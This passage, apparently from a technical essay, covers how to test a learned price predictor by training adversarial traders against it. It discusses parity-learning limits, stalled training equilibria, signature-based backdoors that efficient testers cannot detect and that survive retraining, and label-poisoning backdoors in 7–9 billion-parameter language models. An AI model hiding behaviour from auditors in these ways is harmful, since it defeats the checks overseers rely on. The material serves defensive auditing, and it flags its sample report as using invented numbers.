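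A different training method can also help. *Transformers Provably Learn to Internalize Chain-of-Thought* (2026) proves that a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, can learn large parities if it trains in stages and gets feedback on intermediate steps. A parity of 32 features takes five stages. Without this feedback, no method of the kind studied there can do better than chance with a feasible number of examples and training steps. A tester could reward a trader for working out parts of a pattern, but would first have to guess what the parts are.

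A search can fail badly on such patterns, but it is unclear how often they occur among ordinary claims. *Benign Loss Landscapes Can Coexist with Worst-Case Hardness* (2026) proves that gradient descent can't learn everything that fairly small ReLU networks can represent, but notes that most targets may still be learnable. Its proof covers gradient descent on the full data, not the random batches that most training uses. *Limitations of SGD for Multi-Index Models Beyond Statistical Queries* (2026) says that the usual theory of why parities are hard to learn is only a rule of thumb for random batches, and that it has made wrong predictions in some known cases.

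### Prices that stop the trader from learning

The training game can itself lead both players to stop learning at prices that another trader could exploit. Suppose a trader sells a claim and its negation only while their prices add up to more than 1.05. If the total starts at 1.20, the trader's orders push it down to 1.05, where the trader stops selling and both players stop learning. A different trader could still sell half a share of each claim for a guaranteed profit of 0.025.

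The predictor reached this point because its training lowers the profit of one particular trader, and making that trader inactive does this as effectively as correcting the prices. A tester can check whether this has happened by training a new trader from a different starting point, or by trying a list of cut-offs from 1.00 to 1.10 without using gradients.

### Errors hidden by cryptography

Someone can hide an error in a predictor so that it is practically impossible to find. Goldwasser and colleagues show how to do this with a digital signature, a string that only the holder of a secret key can produce but that a simple calculation can check. The attacker adds this check to a finished predictor. If some unimportant detail of a claim, such as its variable names, contains a valid signature for the rest of the text, the predictor gives a wrong price. Otherwise it behaves normally.

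Under standard cryptographic assumptions, no efficient tester who can only query the original and altered predictors can find any claim on which they differ. The trader class may well contain a profitable trader, since a small program could check a claim's signature and bet on the result. But valid signatures almost never occur by chance, and nobody can write one without the key, so that trader would earn nothing on a tester's claims. It would earn up to a dollar a share on the attacker's claims.

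For two simple kinds of network, Goldwasser and colleagues prove the stronger result that no efficient program can tell whether a network contains a backdoor, even with all the weights and training data. The attacker follows the normal training procedure and tampers only with its random numbers. They also show that a signature backdoor can survive further gradient training, so more rounds of the game might not remove it.

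These attacks require a saboteur, so they matter most when a tester doesn't trust whoever trained the predictor. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) shows that a saboteur who controls only the labels of the training examples can't hide a pattern this well. If the model learned the pattern from labelled examples, a tester with equally many labelled examples from the same source can recover it by running the same training.

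Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using two kinds of secret pattern. When the pattern was a single position in the input, both the attack and the tester's reconstruction succeeded. When the pattern was hard to learn, both stayed at chance, because the model couldn't learn it either. The tester still has to obtain examples that contain the pattern, which may be the hardest part if the pattern is rare.

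### What a small trader cannot detect

The size of a trader also limits what it can detect, however well it trains. *Generalization and Equilibrium in Generative Adversarial Nets (GANs)* (Arora, Ge and colleagues, 2017) proves a similar result for image generators trained against a detector. Suppose the detector has p weights and the generator only repeats a fixed collection of real images. If the collection contains about p/ε² images, ignoring constants and logarithms, no detector of that size can distinguish them from the full range of real images by more than ε. The generator can therefore defeat the detector without producing anything new. Giving the detector more real images doesn't help, because the limit comes from its size.

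The proof relies on the limited number of different detectors of a given size, and the same argument applies to traders. Suppose 56 million claims are true or false at random, and the predictor prices them all at 0.50. There are at most 2^16,000 traders with 1,000 weights of 16 bits each, and the chance that a given one earns more than 0.01 per claim is so small that almost certainly none of them does. Yet every price is wrong by 0.50, and a trader large enough to store the answers would earn 0.50 per claim.

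The result only partly carries over. A price of 0.50 may be the best the predictor could give, as with remote digits of pi, and in that case it isn't a fault. Traders also see the prices, so even a very small trader would profit if the predictor made confident guesses instead.

The program that writes the claims is more likely to lack variety, which is the fault that Arora and colleagues describe. If that program uses only a few templates, the trader's failure is evidence only about claims made from those templates. If a small trader fails on varied claims, that is evidence against simple, widespread errors in the predictor, but not against errors that take many weights to describe.

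### Stronger tests

A tester should freeze the predictor's weights and train new traders against it from random starting points, so that the predictor can't adapt to them and they don't inherit the old trader's blind spots. Lee and colleagues tested their finished learning rule this way. They trained a new exploiter for 300 iterations, twice as long as the exploiters used in training, and let it see the rule's current strategy before each match of 20 rounds. This extra information makes a failure to profit more convincing. In matching pennies, training against exploiters had made the rule less exploitable in all ten runs. In the prisoner's dilemma, the exploiter's advantage fell from 0.106 to 0.078, but only three of five runs showed a drop, so the change could be due to chance.

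The results for the game of Chicken show why testing a rule against a fixed set of opponents isn't enough. In Chicken, two drivers head towards each other and each decides whether to swerve. A rule trained on Chicken scored 2.105 points per round against a fixed set of opponents, while a rule transferred from the prisoner's dilemma scored 1.810. But a newly trained exploiter scored 0.885 more than a standard strategy did against the rule trained on Chicken, and only 0.020 more against the transferred rule. The rule with the better score was therefore far more exploitable. A tester who used only old traders could likewise give the more exploitable of two predictors the better score.

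The tester should also train new traders of several sizes for different lengths of time. If profit is still rising at the largest size or the longest run, the search has not reached its limit. If it levels off at zero, the result is more convincing, although a parity pattern would produce the same flat curve. The tester should pick the best trader on one set of claims and measure its profit on another.

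For small groups of claims with known links, a linear program can calculate the highest guaranteed profit exactly, so there is no need to search for it. Dragonevskiy recommends auditing a finished model with such a program, and never with the trader it was trained against. Andrews and Sarkar used one on forecasts of stock returns two, five and ten years ahead, whose outcomes are not yet known, and found mean guaranteed profits of 0.007 to 0.008 per unit staked. But a result of zero rules out guaranteed profit only on the claims in the group, and large groups have too many admissible worlds to list.

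An exact audit can also measure how good a trained trader is. If the linear program finds a guaranteed profit of 0.15 on some group and the trader secures only 0.03, the trader is capturing a fifth of the available profit. A tester who knows this will give less weight to the trader's failure to find a profit elsewhere.

When an exact audit is impossible, a tester can plant errors and count how many the trader finds. For example, the tester could raise the price of every claim that mentions an even number by 0.10, or make the prices of some claims inconsistent with those of their negations. If the trader finds all of 20 planted errors, the tester can be 95% confident that it would miss at most 14% of errors of that kind. If the trader finds none of them, its failure to make money is not evidence that such errors are absent.

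Planted errors should vary in difficulty and include some parities. The tester could also plant them through training labels, as Kaneko did, because a learned error may resemble a natural one more closely than an altered price does. In one of Kaneko's experiments, the number of exactly labelled examples needed to recover a pattern closely tracked the number needed to install it. But planted errors cover only what the tester thought of, and natural errors may be harder to find.

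The last test measures accuracy, because a predictor can leave no guaranteed profit on a claim and its negation just by pricing every claim at 0.50. A tester can collect claims that a prover settles after training and compare the predictor's Brier score on them with the scores of simple alternatives. Pricing every claim at 0.50 scores 0.25, so a predictor must score lower than that to show that it is useful as well as consistent.

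### What a tester can claim

A tester who has done all of this still can't call the predictor unexploitable. A fair report would name the traders, the claims and the errors that the search is known to miss. With invented numbers, it might read:

Twenty new traders, each with ten million weights, were trained from random starting points against the frozen predictor, for twice as long as the traders used in its own training. The best of them, chosen on separate claims, earned an average of 0.000 per claim on 10,000 fresh claims from the same generator, with a 95% upper limit of 0.024. The same procedure found 18 of 20 planted errors worth at least 0.05 per claim, but none of five planted errors that depended on the parity of more than ten features. An exact audit of 5,000 groups of eight linked claims found guaranteed profits of at most 0.003. On claims settled after training, half of them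 true, the predictor's Brier score was 0.15, compared with 0.25 for pricing every claim at 0.50. Other traders may still profit, and these traders may profit from rarer errors or on claims from other sources.
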